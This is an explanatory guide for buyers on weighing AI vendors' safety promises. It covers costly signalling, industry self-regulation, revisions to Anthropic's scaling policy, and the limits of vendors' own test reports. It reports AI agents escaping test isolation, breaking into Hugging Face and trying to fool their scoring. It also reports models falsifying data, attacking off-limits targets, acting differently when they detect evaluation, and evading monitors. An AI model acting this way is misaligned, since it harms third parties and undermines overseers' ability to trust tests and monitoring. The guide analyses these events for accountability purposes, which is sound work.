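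The same threat can also matter much more to one vendor than to another. Suppose a hospital spends $1 million a year on software and would leave if it discovered that the vendor had broken its promise. That $1 million is 2% of revenue for a specialist vendor with sales of $50 million, but 0.01% for a developer with sales of $10 billion. The hospital alone can therefore put real pressure on the specialist but almost none on the developer, unless many other customers would leave at the same time.

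### What the test leaves out

The vendor in this test is purely self-interested, and real ones may not be. Some managers would keep a promise about dangerous models at a considerable loss because they don't want anyone to get hurt. So failing the test isn't evidence of bad faith, but it means the buyer is relying on the vendor's character, which the promise does little to reveal.

The people in a company also want different things. The manager deciding whether to skip a test may have a bonus that depends on the launch date, and may expect to have left before anyone finds out. That manager stands to gain a lot and lose little by skipping the test, even if the company would be better off keeping its word. Staff can also push the other way by refusing to take part, resigning or telling outsiders. Brundage proposes paying people well for reporting false claims about AI safety, as the US Securities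 and Exchange Commission does for reports of financial fraud. He wants to raise *p* in the test, and hopes that few bounties would have to be paid because companies would expect to be caught.

A developer that sells to the same hospitals every year also risks future sales by breaking its word. It can build a reputation for honest signalling, whereas Spence noted that job applicants are in the market too rarely to build one, so they need something like a degree. A buyer can count the future sales as part of *L*, but they deter the vendor only if it expects to need these customers later. A company that is nearly bankrupt, or that expects one breakthrough to make its current business irrelevant, has less reason to protect its reputation.

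### Advertising as a costly signal

Advertising can itself be a costly signal, so economists have a serious objection to the test, which treats a promise that is costly to break as the opposite of marketing. Bagwell and Ramey trace the argument to work by the economist Phillip Nelson in 1970 and 1974. Milgrom and Roberts turned his ideas into a formal model in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality*, a 1984 working paper that they published as an article in 1986. The model concerns a new "experience good", a product whose quality customers discover only by using it, and advertising that contains no direct information.

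Customers come back only if they like the product. Suppose that a campaign costs 10, first purchases bring in 4, and repeat purchases bring in another 12. (These figures are invented too.) A company with a good product takes in 16 and comes out 6 ahead, while a company with a bad product takes in only 4 and ends up 6 behind. Only the company with the good product profits from the campaign, so customers can learn something from the campaign's existence, even if the ads contain no information about the product. The campaign costs both companies the same, but they earn different amounts from it, which meets the separating condition just as well as Spence's difference in costs.

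This is a good argument, and it shows that spending on advertising can be informative. It applies less well to safety promises, because it depends on customers discovering a product's quality before they decide whether to buy again. A hospital will find out within weeks whether software writes readable notes, but it may never find out whether the developer tested the underlying model for dangerous abilities, and it would probably renew the contract either way. Even for severe errors in summaries, a hospital learns rather little from a year without any, as the earlier calculation showed. A lavish launch may therefore be modest evidence that the product is pleasant to use, but it is hardly any evidence that the vendor will keep its promises about rare disasters.

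The objection does show that the everyday meaning of "marketing" differs from the working definition. Such a campaign is not marketing under the working definition, even if the marketing department paid for it, because a bad vendor could not afford it.

### A pledge that was cheap to join

The American chemical industry provides some of the best evidence on what happens when companies can join a pledge easily and break it without penalty. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, hurt the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to join.

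Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain programmes and specialist staff, but let each company set its own targets. One code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had a policy of removing persistent offenders but had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

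Both *p* and *L* were therefore small, while membership had benefits for a polluter. It made the company look like its cleaner competitors, and after an accident it could argue that it had followed accepted practice.

King and Lenox tested the programme using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and these members owned roughly a third of the facilities. The emissions data came from reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency requires. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored it on how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

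Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than others in their sector, or if they were larger and better known and so had more to lose from the industry's bad name. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler statistical models, but this difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between individual companies or facilities. The researchers advise caution about claiming that the programme made members worse, but are more confident that it did not make them better. The results may be flawed if members reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

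The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully have advertised a large improvement during its programme. A customer would have needed the comparison with non-members to see that the pledge probably did not cause the improvement.

A joint pledge may be weak because a vendor that breaks it bears only part of the loss. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the costs of failed self-regulation often fall on the whole industry. If one signatory of an AI accord behaves badly, customers may think less of every signatory.

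The nuclear power industry did better, according to an account that King and Lenox cite. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had the backing of a government regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The comparison is imperfect because the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition, but its members had more to fear from breaking the rules.

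The chemical industry later tightened its programme. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It introduced third-party certification of members in 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) reported in preliminary results that members' emissions then fell relative to those of other chemical plants. But members still polluted more than non-members, and the yearly rate of decline in their emissions did not change significantly relative to non-members. Outside checks therefore seem to have helped only somewhat.

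Andrew King has since concluded in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation, and that they also need impartial checks. A buyer can ask any AI vendor that cites an industry pledge how many signatories anyone has found in breach, and what happened to them. In the first years of Responsible Care, the association could have answered that it had never expelled a member, but that would have told a customer very little about how clean the members were.

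## Reading a published safety framework and its revisions

A company that publishes its safety framework gives outsiders a dated text to compare with its later conduct. Publication doesn't prove that the company follows the framework, but it makes some departures identifiable. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally called for tests of its models every three months. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported in October 2024 that its latest tests had come three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months in the same update. Customers could hardly have discovered the delay themselves, but the published interval gave Anthropic a definite standard to report against.

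A customer can compare versions only if the old text is still available. Anthropic keeps every past version of its framework on its website, and for some of them it provides a redline, a copy with the changes marked. It lists no redline for version 3.0, by far the largest rewrite, so customers have to compare it with the previous version themselves.

### How to compare two versions

Four kinds of change matter most to a buyer:

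- An obligation has become a goal. The clue is usually a verb, such as "will" turning into "aim to" or "strive to".
- A threshold has moved or disappeared, so that the company has to act later or not at all.
- The company has made its promise depend on what competitors do.
- The company gave little or no notice before the new text took effect.

Companies usually publish a summary of their changes, which is a good place to start but can leave out the most important one. In 2023 Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. In March 2025 it replaced that promise with one to reconsider the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and two months later it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. The changelog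 inside the policy disclosed that the original promise had been dropped, but the summary on Anthropic's website described the changes as minor and mentioned only the new promise. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its higher levels were still largely undefined.

Customers can also check when a framework was revised. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as a technically skilled employee. It activated ASL-3 the same month. Anthropic said that the dangers behind the standard came mostly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. That may well be right, but when a company relaxes a requirement just before having to meet it, customers have reason to ask whether it could have met the old one.

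### The pledge to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of the policy on 19 September 2023. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to scale models (make them more capable) outpaced its ability to make them safe. In a footnote, it said it would not put a model on a lower safety level just because other companies' models were equally dangerous, since the danger from those models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours".

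Anthropic told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that the commitment to pause was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its announcement of the policy was a little softer, describing the system as "implicitly" requiring a temporary pause in training. As late as May 2025, version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

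The pledge always had an escape clause, which Anthropic later widened. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the 2023 exception covered an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then also press the US government to act. The pledge therefore depended on competitors well before 2026, but Anthropic disclosed this only in the footnotes.

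On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge. The table compares the main provisions of version 3.0 with those of earlier versions.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if safeguards are not ready | Anthropic will pause or delay | Anthropic promises a delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
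| Safeguards for much more capable models | Requirements for Anthropic | Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one being a model that could replace an entry-level researcher | One threshold: a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one |
| Protection of model weights from hostile states | Expected at the next security level | An industry recommendation |
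| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 | Anthropic will "maintain or improve on" ASL-3 |

The last row matters because the revision did not weaken any safeguard then in place. What customers lost was an assurance about future models.

Anthropic gave no notice of version 3.0, which it published on the day it took effect. Its rules allow this, since they only require it to share a new version "prior to or on its effective date". Yet Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said he had been pushing for the change for about a year. In its announcement, Anthropic explained its reasons at length but never used the word "pause", so anyone who relied on the announcement could have missed the most important change in the document.

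### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger from AI depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would determine the pace of development, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) also listed practical problems. It had expected thresholds to be clear and to persuade other companies and governments to act, but they turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. By the time longer studies finished, more powerful models were available. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth.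 Some of the safeguards for higher levels looked impossible for one company, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explained that the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown if Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds. He thought this could have been extremely damaging to the company, with little public benefit. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but he wished the pressure did not exist.

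Besides secretly breaching a conditional promise or openly amending it, a vendor that runs its own tests can avoid acting on it by deciding that the condition has not been met. If the evidence is ambiguous, staff can do this without lying, by resolving each doubt in the convenient direction. A larger penalty for crossing the threshold makes this more tempting. A severe promise can therefore make a company's risk assessments less trustworthy unless someone else decides when the promise applies.

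Such a judgement can be close. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and involved more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold. Karnofsky had wanted a new policy for a year, so it would be unfair to infer that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid this one decision. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had decided that the threshold did not require one. Still, customers had only Anthropic's word that the model had not crossed the threshold.

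Karnofsky is defending his own work, so his view that the new policy is better deserves some caution. His account of the pressure is more persuasive because it does not flatter the company. He also concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. He does not believe that any frontier developer would unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. That view is worth taking seriously because he helped to invent such policies.

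Karnofsky believes that without the old policy, or one very much like it, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The work involved many teams with other priorities, and the published standard gave them a common goal. He is unsure whether the improvement was worth the effort. Still, the example suggests that a difficult but achievable promise can change a company's behaviour, even if the company would abandon a much more demanding promise in the same document.

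### What the critics said

Some critics had never believed the pledge. An earlier post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, called Anthropic's presentation of the policy misleading, arguing that the text did not strictly require a pause and that the company was unlikely to pause in practice. After the revision, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in the policy (quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

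Other people had believed the pledge, partly because of what Anthropic's staff told them. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that employees had contrasted the policy with vaguer promises the company might have made. In almost every conversation, they had described it as an explicit commitment that the commenter should hold Anthropic to. This is one person's recollection, but it fits how prominently Anthropic featured the pledge in public.

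Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing one without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They doubt the reaction would be the same if Anthropic admitted the high risk in a report and justified the release. Other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Even so, they came to favour the revision more as they studied it. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

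The critics and Karnofsky both doubt that Anthropic would have paused for long while its competitors continued. If they are right, customers who relied on the pledge were less safe than they thought, and the revision mostly made that explicit.

### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It describes these as "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its own progress in public. By 2 April 2026, it had met two of the goals, launching some ambitious research projects on security and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is much easier than making it work, but Anthropic then replaced the research goal with more detailed ones. It may change any goal, though it says it will "strive to avoid" lowering one simply because it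 could not meet it.

The other replacement is the Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's public models and some of its internal ones. Each report must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks, and must cover any roadmap goals it missed. Anthropic promises a report every three to six months. This schedule is the easiest part of the new policy to check, because a customer only has to see whether six months have passed without a report.

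Checking the quality of a report is harder. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to obtain an outside review only if a model crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report left out important information. Anthropic itself judged whether those conditions were met, and in February 2026 it said none of its models yet required a review, although it was running trials. Karnofsky accepts that the policy does not force Anthropic to write good reports. He hopes outsiders will compare companies' reports and put pressure on the companies whose reports are weaker.

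Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, strengthening some commitments and weakening others. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to approve reviewers and to request an outside review of any Risk Report. Anthropic must carry out any review the trust requests, though the review may be private. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, commits the company to disclosing where it has removed material from a public report. But it no longer guarantees that all regular staff will see the complete report, only that at least 200 employees will. Anthropic cites the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. The change leaves fewer people who could object that the public version hides too much.

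Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for automating AI research in April and again in July. It now counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the second condition, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold has been hard to define, which is believable, but the definition also determines when Anthropic may need an outside review without a request from the trust, and when the promises about competitors apply. A technical edit can therefore postpone several duties at once.

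### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall safety.

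The first promise lapses when a competitor catches up, which is when a delay would become most expensive. A single careless competitor is enough to cancel the second. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones, whereas it now starts with more modest safeguards and adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Since April, Anthropic has stated that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it has not committed to doing so.

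Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

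The public acknowledgement is the valuable part for a customer, who could at least learn that OpenAI had lowered its standard. OpenAI would still decide whether the competitor's safeguards were comparable and how much extra risk was meaningful. If several developers adopted clauses like this, one company's careless release could justify a second company in lowering its own standard, and a third could then cite the second. The industry as a whole could become less safe even if each company stayed slightly safer than the one before it.

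### Late and missing documents

A customer can spot some publication failures, such as missed deadlines, without reading a framework closely. Under the Seoul commitments, xAI had until the summit in France in February 2025 to publish its framework. It produced a draft in time and said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, in May, and published the finished framework in August.

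The draft arguably satisfied the Seoul promise, but xAI missed its own deadline by about three months. The delay is evidence about how xAI treats deadlines, but it is little evidence about the safety of its models. A customer can confirm a missed deadline by checking the company's website, whereas confirming that a developer ignored a threshold might require confidential test results. It is therefore reasonable to ask about an overdue framework or model report, even if it might have contained nothing alarming. Several laws now require large developers to publish frameworks, so failing to publish one may also be illegal.

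### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, saves buyers some of this reading by grading companies in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They relied mainly on public policies, research, news reports, company disclosures and a survey the institute sent to the companies.

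Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts". Meta nevertheless rose from sixth place to fourth. A ranking compares companies with one another on many subjects, so a company can rise in it while weakening a promise that a customer cares about.

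Like the scores for the White House commitments, the grades partly measure disclosure. The survey adds information, but the companies write the answers. Only five of the nine companies completed it, and the other four were Alibaba and the three that received failing grades. Companies with poor safety practices may avoid such surveys, or reviewers may give lower grades when they have less to read. The grades alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

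The grades also reflect the reviewers' opinions. The panel included Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, researchers who share serious concerns about advanced AI, and a panel with other views might have graded the same documents more generously. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. That is a fair point about who is responsible for safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral did not answer the survey.

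The index's finding about weakened pledges is more reliable than its grades because readers can check it against the companies' texts. In Anthropic's case, the two versions of its policy clearly support the finding. The index is more useful to a buyer as a list of changes to look up than as a reason to choose a vendor with a C+ over one with a C.

### Is an openly announced revision a breach?

There is a good case that Anthropic broke no promise. It said in 2023 that it would update the policy periodically, and it published each new version. It also changed the rule before the rule required a pause, at least by its own assessment of its models. Karnofsky argues that people should judge a revision on its merits, because treating every change as dishonourable would discourage companies from making ambitious promises or admitting mistakes. Williams and Freund add that the alternatives were worse.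 Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the pledge and later used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down the extra risk.

The opposing argument is that the pledge was valuable to customers because it seemed to apply even when competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic withdrew it because competitors might do so, although the 2023 footnote had specifically rejected other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. On this view, a company that promotes a pledge for more than two years and then cancels it without notice has let down the people who relied on it, even if the policy allowed it.

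Anthropic had always reserved the power to amend its framework, so it would be wrong to call the revision a secret breach. But many people took the text as an assurance, and a pledge the company can cancel on the same day is only a statement of its current intentions. A hospital signing a five-year contract should give it about as much weight as any other policy the vendor could change tomorrow, and should check for a new version before relying on it again.

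## How much weight a vendor's own test results can bear

Vendors usually run their own tests, so most of what a customer knows about a model's safety is self-reported, meaning that the vendor produced, selected and published the evidence. A self-report can be honest and still mislead the customer.

### One system card, sorted

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, is a good document to practise on because it contains results from OpenAI and three outside organisations. The table sorts some of the card's claims by who besides OpenAI could support them. GPT-5.6 Sol is the earlier model OpenAI uses for comparison.

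| Subject | Reported result | Who could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to clinicians' questions | 64.7 on the HealthBench Professional test, against 60.5 for Sol | Anyone with access to Astra, by rerunning the public test |
| Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages | An average 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds, against 27.0% for Sol | Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security |
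| Attacks on outside targets in simulated hacking exercises | 60 of 499 runs, or 2 of 500 when the rules more clearly ruled out internet access | The UK AI Security Institute |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for Sol | Apollo Research, which tests models for deception |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol | Nobody outside OpenAI |
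| Monitoring of Astra whenever it uses tools | In place for staff and customers | Nobody outside OpenAI |

In principle, a hospital could check Astra's HealthBench score. Longer answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original tests. An outsider who reran the test might have caught that mistake, but no outsider could catch a similar one in the coding simulation. But HealthBench only tests chat answers about health, so even if the score can be reproduced, a hospital buying software to summarise patients' records would still need to know how often the summaries are wrong.

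The outside evaluators' results deserve more trust than OpenAI's own because OpenAI did not design or run the tests alone. Even so, Apollo, which had three days with a near-final version of Astra, believes that the low rates of misbehaviour it found are not substantial evidence about the model either way.

A vendor may give its weakest evidence the most prominent place. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary of the card, cites the coding simulation as evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol. It omits the UK institute's finding that Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when the rules did not mention the internet. A customer has to read far into the card to find that result.

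### How a true result can mislead

The choice of test can decide the result. OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted an off-limits target nearby that would help them cheat. Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting, and Astra never did. The UK institute also tested whether Astra would stay within bounds during a hacking exercise, but it designed the exercise differently and got the 12%. Both results can be accurate, but a customer who had seen only OpenAI's test might have concluded that Astra does not attack off-limits targets. OpenAI itself warns that its result of zero does not establish this.

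Comparisons between models can also mislead, though less obviously, when the test prompts were chosen to defeat one of them. One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests uses a fixed set of prompts that attacking programs wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on 10% of possible prompts, but not the same ones. If a tester collects 100 prompts that defeated the old model, the old model will score 0 and the new one about 90. OpenAI says it expected the older models to do worse for this reason, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that it had not used in training Astra. Astra may well be more robust than Sol, but the gap between their scores is a poor measure of how much more.

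Test conditions may also differ from the customer's. In OpenAI's tests in simulated office software, its model Sol caused harm such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak in 18.8% of cases. With the instructions that users get by default, which tell it when to ask for approval, the rate was 8.0%. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had got worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and said it had largely dealt with this by changing the instructions that its own claude.ai service gives the model. A hospital that uses the model through another company's software cannot assume that those instructions are included.

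Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. If a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it knows it is being tested, and it recognises half of its tests, testers will measure a rate of 1%. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and in 50.6% at the highest. The figure was 9.6% in OpenAI's coding simulation and 0.76% in the real work on which OpenAI based it. OpenAI tried to allow for this by leaving out tasks in which either Astra or Sol had mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model may suspect a test without saying so, and OpenAI could not leave out those tasks.

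Vendors often use their own models to grade the tests, too. In the coding simulation, OpenAI used its own monitor to classify behaviour as serious, based on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, so some of the 53% fall in serious flags could be because Astra reveals less in its reasoning. Astra probably behaves better than Sol, since it also did better in tests that count actions, such as the one with the planted target. But the size of the improvement is less certain than a figure based on 54,218 tasks suggests.

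Customers are least likely to notice the tests that nobody ran. The Astra card is fairly good about disclosing these gaps. For example, OpenAI states that its measurements of communication between AI agents did not cover agents working for the same user, although staff had seen such agents contact each other in internal testing. (An agent is a model that carries out a task by using software over many steps.) However, on 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded its discussion of what the alignment tests could not show, so the first customers had less of this information.

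An outside evaluation can also cover less than a customer assumes. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. METR's summary explicitly does not cover the model's alignment, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A customer who heard only that METR had assessed the model could easily assume that the assessment covered alignment.

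*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives some idea of how much developers leave out. It scored companies out of 100 on what they disclosed about their models and business practices. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the 2025 edition added new indicators and companies, so the fall does not mean that every developer became more secretive. Like the scores for the White House commitments, these scores measure disclosure, not safety.

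### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and compromised parts of its live systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on 20 July it found evidence connecting them to the break-in. It made this public the next day.

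OpenAI (2026) described its testing controls in that first announcement. On 26 August it published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published an independent investigation. The table compares the first announcement with the August findings.

| OpenAI on 21 July | Findings published on 26 August |
|---|---|
| Its tests run in a "highly isolated environment" | Agents in training had obtained unintended internet access by 26 May, and an internal team noticed instances of it at around that time |
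| Its security team discovered the unusual activity internally | Staff had traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test after an alert on 27 June, but advised that there was no need to stop it |
| The agents were trying to obtain the test's answers | The agents could already produce the answers, and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it |

OpenAI had called its July findings preliminary, and the statements in the left-hand column may all have been honest. "Highly isolated" was a fair description of how OpenAI had designed the environment. But a customer would have wanted to know whether the isolation worked, and OpenAI had evidence from May that it sometimes did not. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling a related security incident on 5 July did not know the significance of what the internal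 team had seen. A vendor can therefore make an inaccurate statement in good faith because the people making it are unaware of what their colleagues know. OpenAI conceded in the technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The outside investigation made the scale much clearer. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had been communicating, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They also corrected the account of the agents' motives, finding that most of the agents already had the correct answer. OpenAI's shorter summary agreed, but its technical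 report, published the same day, still described the agents as looking for solutions online.

These figures are approximate. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. The data also missed a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI set the scope of their work and left out the events in May, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it.

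A customer can therefore sort the claims in the August documents the same way as those in the system card. The agent counts have outside support. The account of the missed warnings rests on OpenAI's word, and so does the company's most reassuring claim, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. OpenAI bases that claim on tests it ran afterwards. In one, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the standard ChatGPT setup.

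That claim matters a great deal to a hospital, which uses released products rather than research prototypes. It is plausible, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. But a hundredfold reduction would not eliminate the problem. As a very rough illustration, one hundredth of 700 agents is seven. An outsider would also find the result hard to repeat exactly. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the specific instructions it gave the agents.

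### News that arrives late

Even a complete and accurate report is of little use to a customer who needed it two months earlier. Another OpenAI incident, in June 2026, involved access to a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI became aware of the access in August, and the government learned of it on 10 September, at least 72 days after it happened and at least ten days after OpenAI knew.

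A customer should judge these two delays differently. The gap between June and August is evidence of how well OpenAI can detect what its systems are doing, which good intentions alone would not have improved. The later gap depended on OpenAI's decisions, although a company may reasonably need some days to establish what happened. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took about a week after the attack to discover its part in it, then a day to tell the public. A vendor that promises to notify customers "promptly" could start counting from the event or from the day it found out, and in the Medicare case those dates are weeks apart.

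### When a vendor reports bad news about itself

Vendors do publish findings that make them look bad. OpenAI disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and can sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to. It also called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

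Some admissions are much smaller. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects a statement about which public puzzles from a reasoning benchmark the company had used in training. Anthropic had used the public test puzzles as well as the training ones. The mistake did not undermine the reported scores, which came from a separate set that the company had not trained on, and few customers would have noticed it.

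An admission like this deserves more weight than a favourable result, because vendors have many reasons to exaggerate how safe their models are and few to invent a fault. The odds calculation behind the working definition of marketing shows the difference, here with invented figures. Suppose that every vendor with a better-aligned model says so, and that half of the other vendors make the same claim after finding some test that supports it. The claim then doubles the odds that it is true. Now suppose that half of the vendors whose models have become harder to monitor admit it, and that one in 100 of the others says so by mistake. The admission then multiplies the odds that it is true by 50.

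However, an admission that a model is dangerous can also advertise how capable it is. In its first announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. The admission that Astra is harder to monitor is more persuasive evidence of candour, because it is difficult to imagine a customer buying the model for that reason.

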